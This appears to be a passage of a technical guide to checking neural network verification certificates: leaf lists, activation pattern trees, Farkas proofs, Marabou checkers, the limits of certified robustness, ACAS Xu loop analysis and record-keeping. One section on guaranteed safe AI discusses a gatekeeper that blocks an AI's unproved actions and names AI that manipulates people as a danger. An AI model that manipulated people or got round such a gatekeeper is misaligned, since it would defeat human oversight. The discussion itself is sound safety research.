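When α,β-CROWN splits the input box, it ends with a list of small boxes, the leaves of the search tree, and a certified bound for each. TorchLean's *Verification Certificates* describes a file format for this list, abcrown_leaf_cert_v0_1. For g with b = 0.3, the verifier can prove the property with three boxes, and the file would look like this:

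```
{
  "format": "abcrown_leaf_cert_v0_1",
  "input_dim": 2,
  "root": { "lo": [-0.5, -0.5], "hi": [1.5, 1.5] },
  "leaves": [
    { "lo": [0.5, -0.5], "hi": [1.5, 1.5],
      "lb": [0.3], "threshold": [0.0],
      "witness_idx": 0, "witness_margin": 0.3 },
    { "lo": [-0.5, 0.5], "hi": [0.5, 1.5],
      "lb": [0.3], "threshold": [0.0],
      "witness_idx": 0, "witness_margin": 0.3 },
    { "lo": [-0.5, -0.5], "hi": [0.5, 0.5],
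      "lb": [0.3], "threshold": [0.0],
      "witness_idx": 0, "witness_margin": 0.3 }
  ]
}
```

"Root" is the whole input box, "lb" holds the lower bounds that α,β-CROWN computed for a leaf, and "threshold" holds the values they must exceed. The last two fields identify one bound that exceeds its threshold and give the margin.

TorchLean's checker tests that

- every leaf lies inside the root box
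- at least one lower bound in each leaf marked as verified exceeds its threshold
- the dimensions and list lengths agree

One passing bound per leaf is enough when the property needs only one of several inequalities to hold, as in property 3 of ACAS Xu. When all of them must hold, each would need a separate file. Showing that a ten-class classifier's predicted class does not change, for example, would need nine files, one for each margin.

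The checker does not recompute the lower bounds, so it would accept a file in which a bug in α,β-CROWN had turned a true bound of −0.3 into 0.3. It would also have missed the average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA.

The documentation also lists no test that the leaves cover the root box. Deleting the second leaf from the file above leaves a gap where x1 is below 0.5 and x2 is above 0.5, yet every remaining leaf still passes. The root box stays the same because the export program computes it from the lowest and highest coordinates of the leaves, which have not changed. Deleting a leaf at the edge could shrink the root box, so the user should compare it with the one in the property file.

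A coverage test would be easy to add. Leaves that overlap only at their edges cover the root box if and only if their volumes add up to its volume. Here the areas are 2, 1 and 1, which add up to the root's area of 4. Without the second leaf, the total would be 3, so the test would fail.

With this format, α,β-CROWN's bounds and splitting code stay in the trusted base. The checker can catch a damaged file or a leaf that the verifier closed by mistake. A second verifier can also use the list of boxes, treating each leaf as a separate problem. Small boxes are easier to bound, so a weaker tool with independent code may be able to confirm the whole result. TorchLean's developers describe a similar extension, in which Lean would recompute each leaf's bound from the network.

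### Activation pattern trees

Duong and colleagues designed a format for verifiers that split neurons. The certificate, called an activation pattern tree proof, records which neurons the verifier fixed as on or off in each closed case. It contains no bounds, slopes or multipliers. The notation resembles VNN-LIB. For g with b = 0.3, splitting on z1 is enough, so the proof has two leaves:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
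(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-pwl N_1 ReLU)
(declare-pwl N_2 ReLU)

; the input region
(assert (>= X_0 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_0 1.5))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_1 1.5))

; the counterexample
(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))

; the leaves of the tree
(assert (or
  (and (< N_1 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0))))
```

X_0 and X_1 stand for x1 and x2, Y_0 for g, and N_1 and N_2 for the two hidden neurons. The checker reads the weights from the ONNX file and proceeds in two steps.

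1. It tests that the leaves form a proper tree, in which every split has both an "on" and an "off" branch. If the second leaf were missing, the checker would reject the file, so this format does not allow the gap that a leaf list can hide.
2. For each leaf, it combines the network's equations, the input region, the counterexample condition and the leaf's on-off conditions into one optimisation problem. It then asks a solver whether any values satisfy all of them. If not, no counterexample exists in that case.

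In the first leaf, z1 is negative, so both ReLUs are off and g is 0.3, which contradicts g ≤ 0. In the second, z1 is at least 0, so the first ReLU returns z1. The tree does not split on N_2, so the solver has to check both cases. If N_2 is off, g is z1 + 0.3, and if it is on, g is z1 − (z1 − 1) + 0.3 = 1.3. Both values are positive, which again contradicts g ≤ 0.

Leaving some neurons open keeps the certificate short, but the checker then has to do some searching itself. Each leaf with open neurons is a mixed-integer program, and these are NP-hard to solve in general. A verifier can reduce the checker's work by splitting more often, but this makes the file longer. In the tests, α,β-CROWN's trees averaged 230 leaves, with a median of 179 unstable neurons still to resolve. NeuralSAT's trees averaged 95 leaves, with a median of 545 unstable neurons.

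Duong and colleagues evaluated the format on 400 true robustness properties, 25 for each of 16 ReLU networks. Half the networks were fully connected, with up to 3,072 neurons and 1.7 million parameters, and half were convolutional, with up to 3,920 neurons. Depending on its settings, each verifier proved between 337 and 400 of the properties, and the checker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs.

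A draft of *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* also compared complete toolchains, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem for solving and checking. NeuralSAT and the new checker handled 363 of the 400 problems, while the older verifier Marabou and its checker handled 70. Much of that gap comes from the verifiers, so a fairer comparison of the checkers used 54 problems that Marabou had solved. The longest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 seconds with the new one.

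The new checker has only about 800 lines of Python, but it passes every leaf to Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs. Gurobi is a much larger program that works in floating point. When it reports that a leaf has no solution, the checker accepts the result without evidence, so the original problem remains on a smaller scale. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers to guard against this. They also tested a simplified version of the checker with CrossHair, a tool that explores a program's possible paths, on the assumption that Gurobi was correct. CrossHair found no errors before it ran out of time.

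The checker did not support residual networks when the draft was written. The draft's tests also left out the ACAS Xu benchmark, which verifiers can solve without splitting neurons.

### Certificates that need only addition and multiplication

Farkas' lemma provides evidence for a "no solution" answer from a linear program. Write each linear inequality as p_i(x) ≤ 0, where p_i is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant. The lemma states that the inequalities have no common solution exactly when there are multipliers w_i ≥ 0 for which

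w_1·p_1(x) + w_2·p_2(x) + … = c, where c is a positive constant

The checker needs only the easy direction of this statement. If x were a common solution, every p_i(x) would be 0 or less, so the sum would also be 0 or less and could not equal c.

In the z1 ≥ 0 case of g with b = 0.3, the upper line for z2 is (2/3)·(z2 + 1), which is the same as (2/3)·z1. Let r1 and r2 stand for the two ReLU outputs. A counterexample in this case would have to satisfy these four inequalities:

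| Inequality | Reason | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| r1 − r2 + 3/10 ≤ 0 | g is 0 or less | 1 |
| z1 − r1 ≤ 0 | ReLU is never below its input | 1 |
| r2 − (2/3)·z1 ≤ 0 | upper line for z2 | 1 |
| −z1 ≤ 0 | split condition | 1/3 |

Multiplying each left side by its multiplier and adding the results cancels r1, r2 and z1, and leaves 3/10 ≤ 0. This is false, so the case contains no counterexample. The certificate for the case is the list 1, 1, 1, 1/3. The upper line relies on z2 lying in [−1, 2], so a full certificate must also justify those two limits.

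Computers cannot store 1/3 exactly in floating point, but a checker can avoid rounding by computing with fractions. The verifier can also supply approximate multipliers. If it supplies 0.33 instead of 1/3, the terms in z1 no longer cancel and the sum is 3/10 + z1/300. In the input box z1 is at least −1, so the sum is at least 89/300. This is positive, so the proof still holds, with a slightly smaller margin.

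### Marabou's proofs and the checkers built for them

Marabou is a verifier based on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. When simplex finds that a case has no solution, it has already computed the multipliers that prove it, so recording them takes little extra work. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this recording to Marabou in 2022. The certificate is a tree whose inner nodes are splits and whose leaves hold the multipliers. For bounds that Marabou tightened along the way, it stores one list of multipliers per bound and updates the list at each step, so it doesn't have to record thousands of intermediate bounds.

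They tested this version on 180 ACAS Xu problems, of which Marabou reported 113 as "holds". Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. Of the more than 1.46 million leaves in the trees, 77 failed the check, spread over 16 problems. For each failed leaf, cvc5, a slower solver with more reliable arithmetic, proved within 20 seconds that the leaf contained no counterexample. Marabou's verdicts were therefore right even though parts of its evidence were wrong, probably because of rounding. This suggests using a fast verifier first and a slower, more reliable solver only for the leaves that fail the check.

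The checker from 2022 was a C++ program that nobody had proved correct. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced it with one written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved in Imandra that if it accepts a tree, the problem has no solution. Part of the proof shows that for every split, whether of a neuron or of a single variable's range, the two parts together cover the original case. The leaf-list format lacks this step.

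This assurance makes checking slower. On two sets of small networks, one with 137 ReLU neurons and the other with 32, the Imandra checker confirmed all 456 certificates, each under 5 MB. It took about 25 seconds on average, while Marabou took between 5 and 6 seconds to solve the problem and the C++ checker took at most 0.03 seconds to check the certificate. Checking can therefore be slower than searching, even though it needs simpler code. Desmartin and colleagues attribute part of the delay to exact arithmetic and part to their use of plain lists, which they could replace with faster data structures.

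*Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) instead produces proofs in Alethe, a standard format that several existing checkers can read. It combines Marabou with CaDiCaL. CaDiCaL is a solver for true-or-false formulas, and it chooses which neurons to fix as on or off. Picid also uses the certificates to speed up the search. It finds which split conditions were needed to close a case and skips every other case that contains them, much as BICCOS does with its cuts.

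Before writing a set of multipliers, Marabou tests whether they give a contradiction. If they don't, Picid marks the step as a "hole", meaning the file leaves it unproved. A proof with holes is conditional on those steps, so anyone who receives one should count the holes and use a second solver to settle them.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues tested Picid on four sets of competition problems, for ReLU networks with 64 to 1,024 neurons. They checked the proofs with Carcara, an independent program that uses exact arithmetic but has not been formally verified. More than 99.9% of the proofs passed. Picid gave a wrong "holds" verdict on one problem, and the proof showed the steps where the error could have arisen. Without a certificate, that error might have gone unnoticed. Some problems have no proof because Picid solved them while simplifying the input, before it started recording a proof.

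These certificates are often too large, partly because a verifier derives many facts during its search that the final proof never uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents algorithms that trace which facts each contradiction depends on and delete the rest. The best algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

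### Exact certificates for CROWN bounds

CROWN does not run the simplex algorithm, but its backward pass produces the same kind of multipliers. In the table for g, the multiplier of each ReLU line is the size of the coefficient that CROWN gives that neuron's output, and the 1/3 is the β for the split. A CROWN bound can therefore become an exact certificate in three steps:

1. Convert the slopes, coefficients and β values from floating-point numbers into fractions.
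2. Check with exact arithmetic that each line encloses its activation function between the stated pre-activation bounds, and that those bounds are themselves proved.
3. Add up the inequalities exactly, and bound any leftover terms using the input box.

A bound that was well above zero will stay above zero after the small changes in step 1. If the original bound was above zero only because of rounding, the exact sum will be zero or negative. Step 2 is harder for tanh and sigmoid because their values are not fractions, so the checker needs proved upper and lower limits for them.

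The Marabou tools do not yet go this far. For the 2022 tests, the developers switched off the bounding methods that could not yet produce proofs, and the Imandra tests ran without the bounds that Marabou derives from the ReLU constraints. Such methods make verifiers fast, so their absence partly explains why the certified results cover small networks. Other researchers are in the early stages of work on proofs for verifiers that first replace the network with a simpler one. Such a proof must show both that the property holds for the simpler network and that the simpler network covers all of the original's behavior. Among the working tools, TorchLean's replay comes closest to a checked CROWN bound, but its MNIST test used floating point.

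### Comparing the four designs

| | Replay in Lean | Leaf list | Activation pattern tree | Farkas multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Operations that TorchLean supports | Any that α,β-CROWN can bound by splitting the input | ReLU, fully connected or convolutional; tested up to 3,920 neurons | ReLU; tested up to 1,024 neurons |
| Arithmetic | Floating point in the MNIST test | Comparisons only | Floating point, in Gurobi | Exact, in Imandra and Carcara |
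| Size | Linear bounds for every neuron | Two corners and a few bounds per leaf | On-off conditions for each leaf | Multipliers for each leaf, plus proofs of tightened bounds |
| Checking time | 14 to 23 s for 30 MNIST problems | A few comparisons per leaf | At most 38 s on 54 problems | About 25 s on average in Imandra |
| Still trusted | Lean, its floating-point arithmetic, file conversion | α,β-CROWN's bounds, coverage of the input box | Gurobi, 800 lines of Python | Imandra or Carcara, translation of the network into equations |

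The times come from different problems and machines, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

For a ReLU network with a few hundred neurons, such as those in ACAS Xu, Farkas multipliers give the strongest evidence, and the extra checking time is usually acceptable. For a larger ReLU image classifier, an activation pattern tree is more practical, preferably checked with two different solvers. Neither method works for a controller whose equations include sines and products, so the user can instead export the leaf list, check that the leaves cover the input box, and bound each leaf again with a tool that does not use auto_LiRPA.

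In the longer term, VNN-COMP's organisers want to require a proof for every "holds" verdict. Most solvers for true-or-false formulas can already write proofs in standard formats. Neural network verifiers would first need checkers fast enough for proofs with millions of cases, and a common proof format that covers more than ReLU networks, since the competition also includes vision transformers.

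## What a correct certificate does and does not establish

Suppose the bound is right, the certificate passes its check and the verified file is the one in use. The user then has a theorem about one network, one input region B and one quantity F computed from the network's outputs:

for every x in B, F(x) > 0

The theorem also implies that the inequality holds on any smaller region inside B, and two such theorems about neighbouring boxes combine into one about their union. If every input the network receives in service lies in B, the probability of a violation is zero, whatever their distribution.

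A correct certificate proves a theorem of the form "if x is in B, then F(x) > 0". It doesn't establish what happens outside B or whether real inputs fall inside it, and any conclusion beyond the theorem needs another premise. The theorem is also true whenever B is empty, so if a typo in the property file sets an input's lower limit above its upper limit, a verifier will correctly return "unsat" for any network.

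When a network has few inputs, the surrounding software can check at run time whether they lie in the certified region. For ACAS Xu, this takes ten comparisons, two for each of the five sensor readings, and the software can switch to a backup if any reading is out of range. This check doesn't work for an image classifier certified around a set of test images, because a new photograph is almost never within ε of a test image at every pixel.

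### From certified images to new ones

Certified accuracy therefore describes a sample. In the digit test by George and colleagues, Lean confirmed robustness at ε = 0.02 for 318 of 360 test images, or 88.3%. Each of the 318 results is a proof, but a claim about the next image is a statistical estimate. Its standard error is

√(0.883 × 0.117 / 360) ≈ 0.0169

and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of 85.0% to 91.6%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for proportions near 0 or 1, runs from 84.6% to 91.3%. It estimates the share of all images from the same source that the network would classify correctly and the checker would certify.

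The calculation assumes that the 360 images are independent random draws from the images the classifier will process in use, and that nobody used them to choose the network or its settings. If a few people wrote all the digits, the images are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger. If the classifier later reads forms from a different scanner, the interval may not apply. The interval also gives no protection against an attacker who can choose which image to submit, since the attacker will pick one of the roughly 12% that lack a certificate.

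Showing that a high percentage of new images would pass takes a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% would pass, a developer needs about 3,000 random images, all of which have to pass.

The alternative is to certify each new image as it arrives. For this small linear classifier, a check takes well under a millisecond, though branch and bound on a larger network can take minutes. A certificate for the new image shows that every image within ε of it gets the same answer, so if someone altered the image by no more than ε before it arrived, the original would have got that answer too. A wrong answer can still have a valid certificate if the image was altered by more than ε. The same is true if the classifier simply makes a mistake, because the correct label is unknown in service and the check can only test whether the answer changes. The classifier got 11 of the 360 test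 images wrong, and some of those might have passed such a check. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, warn that users who hear "guaranteed" robustness may expect more protection than they get, which is itself a security risk.

### From a distance ball to a change in the world

A ball of radius ε covers small independent changes to every pixel, but few physical changes are like that. Rotating a picture of a black-and-white sign by a few degrees switches many pixels along its edges from black to white. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε would have to be close to 1 for the ball to include the rotated picture. That ball contains almost every possible image, so no useful property holds on it.

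To certify a rotation, the user needs a formula that gives each pixel as a function of the angle. The angle then becomes the verifier's input. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend an earlier method for flat rotations to movements of the camera. For each pixel, their program works as follows:

1. Divide the range of angles into intervals and compute the pixel's value at sample angles.
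2. Fit one line below the samples and one above.
3. Work out how far the true curve could cross each line between samples, and shift the line by that amount.
4. Pass the lines to a verifier, which bounds the network's output over the whole range of angles.

Step 3 makes the lines sound by using a proved limit on how fast the pixel can change. Suppose the lower line is too high by 0.01 at two neighbouring sample angles, 0.1 degrees apart, and this error changes by at most 0.2 per degree. Every angle between the samples is within 0.05 degrees of one of them, so the error there is at most 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.02. Lowering the line by 0.02 therefore makes it valid for all of these angles.

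The formula also assumes that the scene is flat, like a road marking or a runway, unless the camera only turns about its own centre. It assumes that nothing comes between the scene and the camera, and that the engineers have corrected for lens distortion. A moving camera brings in parts of the scene that the original picture didn't show, so the program has to fill them in, and the choice of filler affects the result. For turns of up to 2.5 degrees, it certified 34% of a set of CIFAR-10 images with black filler and 42% with reflected image content.

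Durand and colleagues tested networks from the VNN-COMP competition on 100 images from each of three datasets. These are the percentages of images whose correct classification provably survives any turn of up to 5 degrees:

| Camera movement | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (rotation within the picture) | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (tilting up or down) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
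| Yaw (turning left or right) | 25 | 7 | 0 |

Roll resembles the rotations that developers often add to training data, which may explain its better results. The certified share also depends on the range of angles. On MNIST, it was 76% for yaw at 1 degree and zero at 10 degrees. Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier, not trained for robustness, that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could certify 16% of its test images against camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% against turns of 1 degree.

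For scenes that are not flat, the user needs a three-dimensional model. The competition's indoor-robot benchmark, which has camera movements of 0.01 millimetres, uses one. Kaulen and colleagues explain that its images are made by projecting a dense scan of the rooms for each camera position.

Fog and ageing paint have no simple formula, so a developer can put a generative network that imitates them in front of the classifier, as with the sheared digits earlier. The certificate then covers every image that the generator produces for control numbers in the box. It covers real fog only if the generator can reproduce real fog. The developer can compare the generator's output with foggy photographs, but this again provides evidence only from a sample. Allowing a small ball of pixel changes around each generated image would allow for minor errors in the imitation but make the proof harder. Durand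 and colleagues mention a related method that verifies three-dimensional changes through an added encoder. It is efficient but modifies the network, so the proof applies to the modified version.

### When the right answer changes inside the region

A classifier that gives the same answer for every input in a region can be correct on all of them only if they all have the same true label. The user normally assumes they do when choosing ε, and the verifier does not check this assumption.

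In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) produced images for which the assumption that the true label stays the same fails. In these invariance-based adversarial examples, the perturbation changes the true label but not the network's answer, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

The experiment used MNIST digits at ε = 0.4. A change of that size can dim a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black background from 0 to 0.4, which is enough to almost erase one stroke and faintly draw another. For each test digit, a program found the closest training image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the test digit within the allowed ε. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an image counted as changed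 if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

The network under attack had a proof of 87% accuracy on the test set at ε = 0.4.

| Images at ε = 0.4 | Changed, according to people | Network agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 made by the program | 37% | 63% |
| 50 made by hand | 88% | 12% |

The certificate was correct. The network's answers on the program's images still matched the original labels 96% of the time, but those labels were no longer right for many of the images, so the 87% did not guarantee correct answers.

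Training for robustness can make this problem worse. On the images that people had relabelled, an ordinary network matched the new labels 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, a network designed to resist small changes, matched them 8% of the time.

A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to find as a perfect classifier. If a measure always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, we could classify any new image correctly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and giving it the label of the nearest example.

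The effect is easiest to produce at large ε, and MNIST was the only image dataset on which networks were robust to such large changes. CIFAR-10 results usually use 2/255 or 8/255, while in the studies that Tramèr and colleagues cite, it took about 25/255 to 32/255 to change what people see. A constant label is therefore a more plausible assumption at the usual values, though the user still has to justify it. One way is to search for the smallest change that makes people relabel an image. Finding one of size 0.3 shows that any ε of 0.3 or more is too large, while a search that finds none supports the assumption without proving it.

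### From one output to a safe flight

A proved property can also be nearly useless. Property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks requires a turn when an intruder is approaching from directly ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. The two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same altitude, they come within 500 feet of each other in at most 0.67 seconds. In that time, a strong turn changes the aircraft's heading by 2 degrees and moves it about 12 feet sideways, which is too little to prevent the near-collision. Any turn satisfies the property, even one in the wrong direction.

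Safety depends on how a sequence of advisories moves the aircraft. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop, in which the networks choose an advisory every second and the aircraft responds. They made the generous assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight.

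Their method works backward from the collisions:

1. List every state in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and divide these states into about 1.27 million small sets.
2. For each set, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep the ones in which they give the advisory that leads to the collision.
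4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

If step 4 always runs out of earlier states, the system is safe. If step 4 reaches 60,760 feet, a collision can develop from a normal start. Bak and Tran keep step 3 finite by rounding the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks, so they never need to bound a network's output. They then replay any collision on the original networks without rounding.

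Bak and Tran usually found a real collision within a minute. In one, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft, which starts to turn as soon as the intruder is in range but cannot get out of the way. In another, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turns it back. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π. These values describe the same direction but are far apart as network inputs, and Bak and Tran suspect that the jump caused the collision. Katz and colleagues had already proved several single-output properties of the same networks, but none covered a jump between successive inputs.

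Random simulation finds some of these failures but misses the extreme ones. On average, 1.5 million random encounters produced 17 collisions when both aircraft were level and 0.07 when their vertical separation was changing. In every collision found in 150 million level encounters, the aircraft carrying the system was flying at 452 feet per second or less, but the backward search found a collision with it flying at 882 feet per second.

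Bak and Tran proved that the version with rounded inputs avoids every collision in part of the operating range, when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. The range could not extend much lower, because the original system has a collision at 964 feet per second. The proof applies to the rounded version, so an operator would have to install that version. It also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, between two checks, and ruling out such a collision would take a further calculation.

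CROWN can also contribute to proofs about a whole loop. The most direct way, described by Li and colleagues, is to bound the next state over a box of starting states, use the resulting box as the next region, and repeat. This covers only a fixed number of steps, and the boxes tend to grow because each one includes some states that the system cannot reach. The invariant sets and Lyapunov functions described earlier cover every future step. Song and colleagues give the argument that a regulator would need: the system starts in the set, no step leaves the set, and the set contains no forbidden state. CROWN proves the second claim for a model of the machine. The starting state and the accuracy of the model need separate evidence.

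### From "unknown" to "unsafe"

Published percentages often don't show this. The zeros for traffic signs in the table above include 178 runs that timed out. Some of the other failures may occur because the pixel bounds allow images that no camera position would produce. A certified share of zero is only a very weak lower limit on the robust share.

A system can be safe even when the result is "violated", because the counterexample may be an input that never occurs, or another component may catch the error. Where the result is undecided, it is often sensible for an engineer to keep the network out of that region. That decision depends on how much risk is acceptable, and the reason to record is that the property has not been proved there.

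### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to make such proofs the basis of safety for much more capable AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a system with three parts. A world model covers the effects the AI could have, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be a proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation. The aircraft analysis has the same structure on a small scale, with the equations of flight as the world model and the 500-foot limit as the specification.

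In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, opposes the larger claims. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model is far too large for verification tools, and that the three-part design still requires someone to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather ask directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson adds, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that its advocates in AI safety have mostly dismissed those limits.

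Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, agrees that bounding the outputs of a large transformer is unlikely to be practical, and proposes a gatekeeper instead. The AI can compute in any way, but it must submit a proof with each proposed action, and a small trusted program blocks the action unless the proof is valid. Methods like CROWN would then have little role in verifying the AI itself.

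A commenter on Dickson's post gives the hardest version of the objection about the specification. A program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, because that is a fact about the program. But to prove that it also harms nothing else, the specification would have to describe every other system the program could affect. For example, the program might send a series of innocent requests to an internet database server and trigger an undiscovered bug. The commenter expects biology to be far harder, since nobody can describe a human body as exactly as a server.

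Omohundro proposes proving properties of the server. If critical software and hardware come with proofs that no attacker of a given kind can break them, nobody has to list every harmful action. This is a more modest aim than proving an AI safe, and it protects only what engineers have rebuilt. Omohundro expects a dangerous period before they finish.

Nora Ammann, another of the co-authors, gave the fullest reply to the critics in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a world model can be sound without being exact, as long as the true value of any uncertain quantity lies within the stated limits. For example, scientists could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins can open a way into a human cell, without simulating a whole body. They would reject any virus with a protein that might do so, which would also rule out some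 useful gene therapies. If observations in service depart from the model, a monitor can switch to a simpler backup.

Ammann also limits the claim to areas where the science is well understood, such as power grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots because natural language is too open to specify. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds replied that advocates talk about closed domains when asked whether the plan is feasible, but about guarantees for powerful general AI when asked why it matters. Another critic noted that Ammann had named AI that can manipulate people as one of the dangers, and asked how anyone would write a sound model of human psychology. A defender answered that the proposal was less than a year old and that projects to test it already had funding.

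The objection that proofs take too much labour has weakened since then. Ammann cited AI systems whose success rate on a standard theorem-proving test had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Such systems have since improved far beyond that, but faster proving does not provide the specification that a proof needs.

The impossibility results that some critics cite against such guarantees have limited scope. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that a system cannot be safe, trusted to be safe and generally intelligent all at once, where "safe" means never making a false claim and "generally intelligent" means always matching or exceeding human capability. These definitions are strict, so the result does not cover a system that may decline some tasks. An older result is that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe.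 Engineers can still verify particular programs, such as one that only prints "I am not dangerous" and is therefore entirely predictable, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) points out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*.

The practical difficulty is finding a world model broad enough to be true and narrow enough for the proof to succeed. In the aircraft example, a model that lets the intruder turn freely covers every real pilot, but no advisory system could pass, because a faster aircraft that is trying to collide can do so. If the intruder must fly straight, a proof is possible for some speeds, but real intruders turn. Engineers have to choose limits in between and defend them with evidence about how pilots fly, which they can get from flight records. For an AI that talks to people, nobody has yet proposed limits on those people's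 responses that are both credible and tight enough to support a proof.

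## Recording the result as verification evidence

A proof that F(x) > 0 can support a decision only if other people can identify the exact network, inputs and software it concerns. The network, the property and the time limit specify the verification query, but the result also depends on the verifier's version, its settings and the machine it runs on.

### The fields of the record

A hash is a short string computed from the contents of a file. If one weight changes, the hash changes too, so two people can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same file.

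| Field | What to write | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network | File name and hash | A new version often keeps the old name |
| Preprocessing | Each scaling, cropping and reordering step, with its constants | The same ε covers different changes before and after scaling |
| Property | The property file and its hash | A reviewer can check the negation and the order of the outputs |
| Input region | Lowest and highest value of each input, as the verifier received them | A stated ε does not determine the box |
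| Verifier | Repository, commit and library versions | If developers later report a bug, users can tell whether it affects the result |
| Settings | The complete configuration file | Different settings can turn "unknown" into "holds" |
| Precision | Number format in the verifier and in the deployed network | Rounding can change the sign of a small margin |
| Hardware | Processor, graphics card and memory | Hardware affects rounding and timeouts |
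| Time limit | The limit and the time used | A faster machine may settle a problem that timed out |
| Verdict | Holds, violated (with the input) or unknown | Anyone can rerun a violating input |
| Smallest margin | The lowest certified bound, rounded down | It indicates how much rounding or quantisation the result can withstand |
| Certificate | File, hash, checker version and the checker's answer | A reviewer can repeat the check without the verifier |
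| Counts | Problems attempted, proved, violated, unknown, timed out and crashed | A list of successes alone hides the failures |

The training code cannot replace the network's hash, because rerunning the code can produce a different network. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeating the same training run on different platforms changed the accuracy by 2.9%.

The record needs the input region's actual numerical bounds because software often adjusts the region. For example, CTRAIN, a library for certified training, writes property files for α,β-CROWN. According to CTRAIN's *abCROWN*, the library clips each interval to the range of valid input values. For a black pixel with value 0 and ε = 0.1, the verifier therefore receives [0, 0.1] instead of [−0.1, 0.1].

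Branch and bound stops once every case has a positive lower bound, so the smallest margin it reports may be 0.000001 even if the true minimum is 0.3. A user who needs a particular margin should include it in the property, as with the allowance for rounding.

An example in MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* runs plain CROWN on 20 images of digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.01, and reports 4 verified, 13 violated and 3 unproven. Reporting only the 4 verified images would be accurate but misleading, because it would leave out the 13 violations, which are final, and the 3 unproven images, which branch and bound (switched off in this example) might settle.

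The record should count crashes separately from problems that α,β-CROWN could not settle, because one CTRAIN function returns "unknown" for both. The function also multiplies the running time of unsettled problems by 10, as a penalty for use in tuning. With a 600-second limit, such a problem can appear as 6,000 seconds, so the record should use the original times.

### What to save from α,β-CROWN

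In the Python interface that Li and colleagues describe, a verification call returns a status of "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and a separate call computes lower and upper bounds. A script that prints only the status therefore does not record the margin.

The instructions for *β-CROWN*'s code state that one configuration file defines all the verifier's parameters, so that file belongs in the archive. CTRAIN switches on the saving of results explicitly and names the output file. A configuration for a recorded run could include these lines:

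```
general:
  save_output: true
  output_file: result.pkl
  seed: 1
  deterministic: true
bab:
  timeout: 60
```

The .pkl file uses Python's pickle format. Opening a pickle file from an untrusted source can run harmful code, so the team should also give reviewers the results as plain text. CTRAIN deletes its temporary configuration file after each run, so anyone who uses it this way needs to keep a copy.

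Deterministic mode makes runs easier to repeat but slower, and MathWorks lists it as off by default. Other defaults, some of which depend on the chosen algorithm, include 100 steps of slope optimisation before branch and bound, 50 steps during it, and an attack with 64 random restarts. MATLAB applies these values at run time and does not show them in the options object, so saving that object does not save all the settings. The user should set the important values explicitly and record the software version.

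Some settings affect what a verdict means, so a reviewer needs to know about them. For example, GenBaB's configuration for the power-grid benchmark, *ml4acopf /config.yaml*, sets an attack tolerance of 0.0001, which may affect which inputs count as violations. It also specifies a change to the structure of the ONNX graph before verification.

The repository the verifier came from also matters. Ladner and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN team keeps a separate version for reproducing its 2026 competition results and asks people to use the main version for everything else.

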